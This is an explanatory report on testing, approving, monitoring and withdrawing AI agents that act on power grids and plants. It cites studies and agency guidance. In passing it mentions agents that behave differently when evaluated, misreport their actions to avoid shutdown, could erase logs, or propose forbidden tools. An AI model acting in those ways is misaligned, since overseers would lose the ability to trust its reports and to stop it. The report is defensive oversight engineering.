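In September 2026, Mylonas and colleagues described an assistant for a simulated copy of the Greek transmission grid. It shows how software can prevent an agent from skipping approval. The language model can only propose calls to nine permitted tools, and each request is limited to five steps. Three of the tools need approval. When the model proposes a call to one of them, the software suspends the call, issues a single-use code and shows the operator a prompt. The code is valid only for that user, session, tool and set of inputs, and it expires after five minutes. The operator's approval uses up the code and lets the call run. A chat message claiming that a manager has approved the action has no effect.

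These rules held in every test run. In the main series of 590 runs, the model proposed a tool outside the list 15 times, and the software blocked it each time. With the step limit switched off, 33 of 78 runs went beyond five steps, and one reached 14. The software also inserts every number in an answer from the calculated results, with its unit, time and source. When the whole software layer was removed, every number was supported in only 39% of the answers.

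The tests also show that enforcing approval does not ensure that anyone catches a wrong proposal. In 60 runs that called for approval, the model made three wrong proposals, each of which would have simulated the loss of one line when the user had asked for two. The software correctly held all three for approval, but the test script standing in for the operator approved proposals without judging them. At that error rate, 40 proposals a shift would include about two wrong ones, although 60 runs of 12 different requests are too few for a reliable rate.

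In another 11 of 310 runs, the model chose the wrong tool or inputs, such as forecasting generation instead of load or using the neighbouring hour. Each answer included its source and time, so an attentive operator could have noticed the error. Mylonas and colleagues plan to test whether operators do notice, in a simulated control room with and without the assistant. The three tools that need approval only run simulations and forecasts, so the results provide little evidence of how operators would treat commands to live equipment.

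### The case for working with human decision makers

*Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems*, a paper by Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues for a 2026 summer symposium of the AI research association AAAI, argues that AI must work with human decision makers wherever its actions have direct physical consequences. They write that autonomous responses may be faster but often don't account for the physical process and its circumstances. They also acknowledge that a human operator can watch only so many systems and absorb only so much information.

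One design for a fleet of small nuclear reactors divides the work among four agents. One looks for weaknesses in a simulated copy of the control systems, another proposes repairs, a supervising agent coordinates these two, and a fourth audits the findings before a person sees them. The agents may only observe and report unless someone authorises a change. Fixed rules reject some requests outright, such as one to raise the coolant temperature above its limit.

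Rodiles Delgado and colleagues ran 25 simulated sessions for each combination of model and fleet size. A session succeeded if the agents found the weakness, judged its severity correctly, cited the right part of an industrial security standard and refused unsafe commands. With one reactor, success ranged from 84% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 96% for Claude Opus 4.1. With three reactors, those rates fell to 72% and 91%, and the slower model took almost two minutes to produce its report.

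Some of the published rates, such as 93% and 89%, are hard to interpret because 25 pass-or-fail sessions can only give multiples of 4%, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The design gives a person the final decision, but no operators took part in the tests, so the results don't show whether that person would decide well. The paper also leaves operators' workload for later research. The argument for human involvement therefore depends on operators knowing things that the agents do not.

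### Whether approval only moves the blame

An owner may add an approval button mainly so that someone other than the owner or the supplier is responsible when a command goes wrong. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a person can remain responsible for the final decision while the system changes what they pay attention to and how confident they feel. The paper is about decision-makers such as judges, doctors and recruiters, but a control-room operator is in much the same position. After an accident, the log shows the operator's name next to a command that the agent chose using data it had selected.

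The main argument for human approval is that operators may know things that no database holds. A crew may have telephoned to say that a breaker is sticking, or a hospital may be running on its backup generator for the afternoon. An operator who knows this can refuse a command that every calculation supports. Reviewing commands also keeps operators familiar with the grid or plant, and they will need that familiarity when the agent fails.

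This reply is convincing only if the operator does some of the thinking. Operators exercise judgement when they choose between several plans, as at TenneT, or work out their own plan before seeing the agent's, but probably not when they click "approve" forty times a shift. If the owner cannot give operators the time and information to make a real decision, it is better to give the agent less authority or to limit it to commands that are harmless when wrong.

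The owner should also record the conditions of each approval, including how long the operator had to decide, what the screen showed and how many alarms were active. If an investigation finds that the operator had 20 seconds, 60 active alarms and no reading except the agent's, the fault lies in the approval step, and a different operator would probably have approved the command too.

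## Testing, gradual introduction and withdrawal

An owner should introduce a response agent in stages, so that most of its mistakes are found before they can affect equipment. Each stage adds something the earlier ones left out, such as real controllers, live data or a busy operator. The owner should write down the criterion for passing each stage before seeing any results, because a team that has spent a year on an agent will be tempted to explain away the agent's failures.

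CISA and its partner agencies recommend starting with simple tests on equipment built for testing, then moving to realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then testing in production. In May 2026, ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber-security centre, and agencies in four other countries published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which advises owners to expand an agent's access and independence gradually and to reduce them again after failures.

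### Seven stages

The criteria in this table are illustrative, and an owner of dangerous equipment would need stricter ones.

| Stage | Criterion for passing | Faults it can reveal | Faults it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recorded cases | No dangerous proposal in 300 different past events | Invented numbers, overlooked alarms, wrong tool calls | Effects of the agent's own commands |
| 2. Simulation | No dangerous command in 3,000 different simulated events | Steps in the wrong order, harmful combinations, endless retries | Errors that the simulator and the agent share |
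| 3. Hardware in the loop | Every permitted command works and every forbidden one fails, even over a slow or broken connection | Wrong units or addresses, delays, repeated commands | Mistakes in the site's wiring and records |
| 4. Shadow operation | No dangerous proposal in 300 live events across summer and winter | Old readings, alarm floods, outdated notes | Operators' reactions, faults in the command route |
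| 5. Advice only | Operators refuse at least 18 of 20 planted bad proposals | Confusing screens, overreliance, extra workload | Faults in the command route |
| 6. Approved commands | Equipment carries out 300 commands exactly as approved, without harm | Expired approvals, commands that equipment carries out wrongly | How the agent would perform without an operator |
| 7. Narrow autonomy | Errors stay below the threshold for withdrawal | Errors that operators had been correcting | Rare events that have not yet happened |

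Testing on recorded cases takes little effort, but a recording shows only what followed from the action actually taken. If the operator opened line 2 and the agent proposes opening line 1, engineers need a solver to work out what would have followed. The cases should also include bad information. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a review of research on agents that run computer networks and IT services, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) argue that tests should include missing data, incorrect tickets and outdated procedures, because an agent tested only on clean descriptions will look safer than it is.

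In simulation, the agent's commands change the simulated equipment, so testers can see whether a plan works from beginning to end. If the simulator and the agent's solver use the same network model, a wrong phase label affects both, and the test doesn't reveal it. Testers can avoid this by keeping a correct model in the simulator and adding errors to the agent's copy, as Xia did in the feeder study.

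In hardware-in-the-loop tests, engineers connect real controllers and relays to a simulator that supplies the voltages and currents they would measure on a grid. These tests can reveal errors that a software-only simulation misses. For example, an agent may request "50", meaning 50 megawatts, from a controller that expects a percentage. The agent's developers could easily make the same mistake when writing a software simulator, which would then accept the number as megawatts, but a real controller would treat it as a percentage.

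Shadow operation means running the agent on live data while software records its commands without carrying them out. The operator handles the event as usual, which changes the grid, so only the agent's first proposal can be compared directly with the operator's response. The software should end the case once the agent submits its plan. Otherwise the next readings would show that no switch had moved, and the agent might try again. According to ASD's ACSC, agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, so the prompt should not mention the test.

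Once operators start reviewing the agent's proposals, the owner has to keep counting the ones they refuse. If operators approve 300 good proposals and refuse 5 dangerous ones, the agent has failed 5 times in 305, even though no harm occurred. An owner who looked only at the commands that reached equipment would see no failures and might wrongly conclude that the operators were unnecessary.

Few agents should reach the last stage. The ceilings proposed earlier allow an agent to act alone only where the worst result is an inconvenience, and ASD's ACSC similarly advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Bilal and colleagues found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change configurations or act without supervision. Their evidence comes from IT, where mistakes are usually easier to reverse than in a plant.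 They propose a written contract for each degree of authority, listing the permitted tools, required evidence, independent checks and duties to reverse a change. The owner could complete one before each stage.

### What to measure

A single accuracy score would hide the differences that matter most. Suppose testers run 1,000 events, and in 200 of them the grid is in an unsafe condition. They need at least five measures:

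- The false-safe rate is the share of unsafe conditions that the agent reports as secure. If it reports 6 of the 200 as secure, the rate is 3%. Dividing by all 1,000 events would give 0.6%, which looks better but answers a different question. This is not the same as the PowerAgentBench-SS measure of that name.
- Severity-weighted wrong commands count each error according to the harm it could do.
- Missed responses are events in which the agent should have acted or called someone but did neither in time, as a share of all events that needed a response.
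- Useful commands refused are safe, helpful commands that the agent or its command check rejects, as a share of all such commands.
- Time to respond runs from the alarm to a proposal that an operator can use. The slowest 5% of responses matter more than the average, because an agent that usually takes one minute but sometimes takes ten will miss some deadlines.

The severity-weighted score is

S = (w₁ × k₁ + w₂ × k₂ + w₃ × k₃) / N

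where k is the number of errors at each level of severity, w is the weight of that level and N is the number of events. Suppose the owner gives a weight of 1 to an inconvenience, 10 to a local outage and 1,000 to an error that could injure someone. In 1,000 events, agent A makes 30 minor errors and agent B makes 4 minor errors and one that could injure someone. Agent A scores 0.03 and agent B scores about 1.0, although B made only five errors. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the owner should also report the most severe errors separately and allow none of them in the test.

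The owner must report wrong commands, missed responses and blocked useful commands together, because an agent that never proposes anything makes no wrong commands but misses every response, and a check that blocks everything stops the useful commands along with the harmful ones. The owner should also collect the same figures for operators using their present tools, since an agent that misses 4% of responses could be better or worse than they are.

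### How many clean trials are enough

Testers often report that an agent made no dangerous errors, but how much this proves depends on the number of trials. If the agent fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, which statisticians call a one-sided 95% upper bound:

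(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The last column below uses the control room described earlier, which handles 600 feeder faults a year.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as | Time to collect from live faults |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 6 days |
| 30 | 9.5% | 18 days |
| 300 | 1% | 6 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 years |

Even 300 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 1%, which in the earlier example produced a wrong proposal every two and a half shifts. If one of the 300 trials fails, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, and the testers would need about 475 trials in total, with only that one failure, to bring it back to 1%. They should fix the number of trials in advance, because stopping when the results look good makes the agent appear safer than it is.

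The bound applies only to events like those in the test. If 290 of the 300 events were ordinary and 10 involved missing measurements, the agent could still fail in up to 26% of events with missing measurements. Testers should therefore choose the number of trials separately for each type of event that could cause serious harm.

Running one scenario many times does not solve the problem. Suppose testers run 30 scenarios ten times each and see no failures in 300 runs. The runs of each scenario share the same alarms, network and difficulty, so an agent that handles a scenario correctly once will probably do so again. If the results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.8, the earlier formula for correlated models gives

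10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2

independent trials for every ten runs. The 300 runs are then worth about 37 trials, and the bound is about 8%, not 1%. Repeated runs are still useful for another purpose, since they show whether the agent gives different answers to the same alarm.

A new model version restarts the count of trials because the earlier ones tested a different system. The new version may do better on average and still fail on an event that the old one handled well. A new prompt, tool or document collection can have the same effect. If a supplier replaces its model every six months, a control room with 600 faults a year will barely finish 300 live trials before it has to start again. The contract should therefore let the owner keep a tested version.

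Staff can test the new version of the agent by rerunning saved events, which may take hours instead of months. But if developers have used those events to improve the agent, good results show only that it handles events they already knew about. The owner should keep some events hidden from the developers and replace any the developers learn about.

An owner with 600 faults a year cannot show a failure rate of 0.1% from live events alone. Most of the evidence has to come from simulation, whose results are only as good as its network model. An owner who needs a lower failure rate than testing can establish should give the agent less authority and rely on independent protection.

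### A grid agent on 100 to 100,000 buses

An agent can also pass its tests because the test network is too small. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (July 2026), Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles tested how a grid agent copes with larger networks and harder tasks. They found that nearly all of five published agents, including GridMind and Grid-Agent, shared the same basic parts, such as a solver connection, stored results and a step that interprets them. Most of these agents had no public code and data, so the researchers used a generic agent of their own with the same parts.

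Tsybina and colleagues made the test networks more realistic. Some standard networks have no limit on how much power a line can carry, so almost any plan works. The researchers think GridMind's results on such networks are therefore a poor guide to its results on larger ones. They added limits on lines and generators to a 100-bus network, then joined copies of it to make networks of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 buses. A large transmission operator runs a network of about 10,000 buses.

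Each of the six tasks had a level, which is roughly the number of operations needed to complete it. The plan was to give each task to two language models ten times on each network, for a total of 480 runs. The table shows successful attempts.

| Level | Task | 100 buses | 1,000 buses | 10,000 and 100,000 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find every bus that could supply a new 100 MW load | GPT-5.4: 10 of 10; DeepSeek V4 Pro: 5 of 10 | GPT-5.4: 10 of 10; DeepSeek V4 Pro: 5 of 10 | No results |
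| 2 | Check whether a new generator at each bus could deliver its full reactive power | Both: 10 of 10 | Both: 10 of 10 | No results |
| 3 | Add a load, then test single failures around the three nearest buses | None | None | None |
| 4 | Find the least spare generation that covers any single failure | None | None | None |
| 5 | As level 3, but with two failures at once | None | None | None |
| 6 | As level 5, and propose remedies | None | None | None |

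The tests on large networks failed because of the software around the language model. The software copied the whole network for every bus it tested, so ten times as many buses took about a hundred times as much work. It also sent the model a list of every element, which was more text than the model could accept. A newer version responds to the first two tasks on a network of 10,000 buses, according to Tsybina and colleagues, but its results are not yet published, and a network of 100,000 buses still needs too much memory.

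The agent failed the harder tasks for a different reason. It had functions for testing a network but none for working through a set of failures and finding remedies. At level 3, GPT-5.4 used 50,000 to 100,000 tokens working out what a failure was and exploring the nearby network, but never sent a failure to the solver. DeepSeek added the load and in one attempt listed the failures to test, but got no further. The N-1 criterion is based on single failures, so an agent that cannot test them is not ready to advise on opening a line.

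DeepSeek's failures at level 1 show why repeated runs are not independent. In half of its attempts, it left out the load's reactive power, noticed the omission and ran the calculation again. But the software had stored the first result without recording the reactive power, so the second run returned the same wrong numbers, and asking the agent to check its work could not have corrected them. The ten failures across two networks therefore came from one omission and one storage fault.

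Even in the successful runs, when either model went beyond the task to recommend the cheapest option or comment on the results, its statements did not match the solver's numbers. This would worry an operator more than a missing result, because the recommendation would look complete.

The study covers planning work, not live faults, and uses one task, in one wording, at each level. Tsybina and colleagues call for more efficient software, more detailed guidance and functions for the agent, and public tests that others can repeat. Before starting shadow operation, an owner can respond to these results by asking a supplier for tests on a network of the owner's size, with realistic limits.

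### The Department of Energy's testbed

Utilities may soon be able to run such tests on a shared platform. On 16 July, the US Department of Energy's office for energy-sector cyber security (CESER, 2026) announced Stormbreaker with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Stormbreaker is a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and OT. It extends Mjölnir, a platform CESER announced in April, where users upload an AI model and test how it responds to deliberate attacks.

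Stormbreaker offers two kinds of test. In configuration transfer, testers change one or more parts of the system, such as the prompt, the tools or the simulated equipment, and measure the effect. A utility could give an agent the same 300 feeder alarms before and after changing its prompt and see which proposals differ. In limit discovery, testers make a scenario harder until the agent fails. They might start with one tripped line, then add a missing measurement, a second tripped line and a misleading maintenance note.

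According to CESER, ordinary benchmarks compare models on a fixed set of tasks, so they vary only the model, which is one of many things that affect an agent's behaviour. Stormbreaker suits an owner better, since the owner will change prompts and tools as well as models. CESER's announcement gives no test results or pass marks. CESER invites utilities, grid operators and suppliers to ask for access, but a utility would still have to set its own criteria and supply scenarios that resemble its own grid.

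### Monitoring the agent in service

Testing continues after the agent goes into service and depends on good records kept under the agent's own identity. For each proposal, the log should contain the exact input, the versions of the model and prompt, every tool call and result, the command check's decision, the name of anyone who approved the command, and the measured effect. Separate software should write the log. ASD's ACSC recommends running agents where they have no permission to change logs, because an agent with that permission might remove the evidence of an error, even by accident during routine cleanup.

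An agent's performance can drift without any event that staff would notice. New solar units may change the voltages on a feeder, the supplier may update the model, or engineers may start writing their notes differently. The owner can narrow down the cause by running the same 100 saved events every week. Different answers to these events mean that something in the agent has changed. If live results get worse while the answers stay the same, the grid or its data has probably changed.

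The owner also needs a threshold for returning to conventional control. The rule suggested earlier was two errors in fifty proposals. The table shows how often that rule and an alternative would trigger, assuming independent errors and separate blocks of proposals.

| Rule | Chance of withdrawal at a 1% error rate | Chance of withdrawal at a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 errors in 50 proposals | 9% | 72% |
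| 3 errors in 100 proposals | 8% | 88% |

If the owner has accepted a 1% error rate and the agent makes 40 proposals a shift, the first rule withdraws an agent that is working normally about once every 14 shifts. It also misses a fivefold increase in errors in more than a quarter of blocks. The second rule detects the increase more reliably, but each block takes twice as long. An owner could use the second rule for minor errors and withdraw the agent after a single error that could have injured someone or cut off power to a large area.

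### Stopping an agent halfway through a sequence

Withdrawal is easiest between events, but the owner must also be able to stop the agent during one. The remedy for the feeder alarm described at the start was to move a few streets to a neighbouring feeder by operating two switches. To avoid interrupting supply, the agent first closes the switch that joins the two feeders, then opens the switch that connects the streets to their original feeder.

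| When the agent stops | Condition of the grid | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first command | Streets on the original feeder with low voltage | An operator takes over the alarm |
| After the first command | Both feeders joined together | An operator completes or reverses the transfer within minutes |
| After the second command | Streets on the neighbouring feeder | An operator checks the voltage and leaves the switches alone |

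Leaving everything as it is would be wrong after the first command, because the feeders are then joined. Current can flow from one to the other and overload the lines, and a fault on either may disconnect both. The safe fallback depends on the step, as it did in the three-line network, so the operator's screen should show which step the agent had reached.

The stop control must not depend on the agent's cooperation. ASD's ACSC warns that an agent may misreport its actions to avoid being shut down. When the operator presses the control, separate software should revoke the agent's account, close its command route and delete any commands still waiting. A controller may still carry out a command it has already received, and the agent's log shows only what the agent requested, so the operator has to read the actual position of every switch involved.

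Australian agencies have published advice on these controls for agents in general. ASD (2026) recommends live monitoring of agents used in cyber defence and a way to halt them. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, a standard for Australian government bodies, lists kill switches, a return to the last known safe state and secure decommissioning. It warns that an agent that has not been properly removed may keep its access and continue to act. An owner who permanently withdraws an agent should delete its accounts, keys, scheduled jobs and network routes, keep the logs, and then try to log in as the agent to check that the removal worked.

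### Restoring the equipment and finding the cause

Restoring an earlier version of the agent's software does not restore the equipment, and putting every switch back where it was can make matters worse. Suppose a wrong command cuts off a feeder rated at 8 MW that was carrying 6 MW on a winter evening. After two hours the houses are cold, so all the electric heaters will start at once when the supply returns, and demand may reach 9 MW. The operator has to reconnect the streets in groups and wait for demand to fall before reconnecting the next group. Each restoring command should go through the same check as any other command, using new measurements.

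Before anyone restarts or updates the agent, staff should save its logs, memory, documents and settings. They can then replay the event from the same inputs, but one replay is not enough, because the agent's answers can vary. If the agent sends the wrong command in 15% of runs, a single replay will look normal 85% of the time, while twenty replays have about a 96% chance of showing the error at least once. Staff can then change one input at a time, for instance by removing an old maintenance note, and see whether the error disappears.

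An investigation needs to explain both why the agent gave the wrong command and why every other safeguard let it through. ASD's ACSC recommends Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), which looks for causes in how people, software and equipment interact. If an agent opened the wrong line, investigators would also ask why the command check used an old rating, why the operator had 20 seconds to decide, and who had agreed to that limit. The same investigation is worth doing when a safeguard stops the command, because the safeguard might not stop a similar one next time.

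### AIR and the limits of undoing an error

An agent can also try to correct its own errors immediately. AIR, short for Agent Incident Response, is a framework for this that Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, tested on three kinds of agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-5. Developers write rules with three parts: the tool that triggers the rule, a description of the harmful condition, and the remedy. The process has four steps:

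1. After the agent uses the named tool, it inspects its surroundings and decides whether the harmful condition exists.
2. If it does, the agent contains the harm and restores a safe condition, then abandons its original task.
3. The agent writes a new rule that describes the kind of plan that led to the incident.
4. Before later actions, the agent compares each plan with the new rule, and the software blocks any plan that matches.

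In one example, the agent copies a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. The remedy is to delete the copy and check that no other sensitive files are exposed. The new rule then blocks plans to copy files from system folders into users' folders.

Xiao and colleagues report success rates above 90% for detecting incidents, remedying them and preventing repeats. In a simulated household, the agent caused 143 incidents, detected all of them and remedied 134. In a web browser, it caused 47, detected 44 and remedied 43. The framework raised no false alarms in 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, although the agent completed only 8 of the browser tasks. By the calculation above, even 50 independent tasks without a false alarm would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as about 6%.

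The results for an agent that writes and runs computer code are the most relevant to a plant. The agent caused 567 incidents. In 445 of them (78%), the harm was irreversible, as when the agent deleted a sensitive file or posted one online, so Xiao and colleagues did not score a remedy. The high success rate for remedies covers only the other 122. In the 445 irreversible incidents, AIR could detect the harm and try to prevent it from happening again.

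AIR would also be slow for many grid faults. In the household tests, detection took an average of 8.6 seconds and the remedy another 22.2 seconds. In the 2011 Southwest blackout, two transformers disconnected less than 40 seconds after the first line tripped, so an agent that took 31 seconds to respond would have left almost no time for its remedy to work. The checks made safe household tasks take 44% longer.

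In AIR, the agent that causes an incident must also detect and remedy it. If the agent opens a line because of a wrong load figure, it may use the same figure to check the result, which is a common-cause failure. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning. They suggest passing cases to a person when the agent is unsure, but this helps only if the agent can tell that it may be wrong.

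Automatically written rules could cause new problems. After an incident in which opening line 1 overloaded the other two lines, an agent might write a rule against plans to open line 1. The rule would be right when the lines carry 200 MW but would block safe maintenance at 120 MW. It would also change the agent's behaviour without a review, so the count of clean trials would have to restart. When a language model wrote the original rules, some of its remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file.

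A plant owner can still use AIR's structure. Engineers would write the rules and review each new one before it took effect. Ordinary software would test for the harmful condition using independent sensors, and the remedy would be a sequence that staff had already tried on the equipment. For example, the software might reopen a cooling valve if the reactor's temperature started to rise within a minute of the agent closing it.

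Many physical effects cannot be remedied this way. An operator can reclose a breaker in seconds, but this does not help a patient whose breathing machine stopped during the outage. Released gas does not go back into the tank, and a batch that has set in a reactor may have to be cut out. Overheating can permanently weaken a power line, even if the current later returns to normal, and a transformer's insulation ages faster each time it runs too hot, without triggering an alarm. For commands that could have such effects, the owner has to rely on safeguards that act before harm occurs, and inspect the equipment afterwards even when every reading looks normal.
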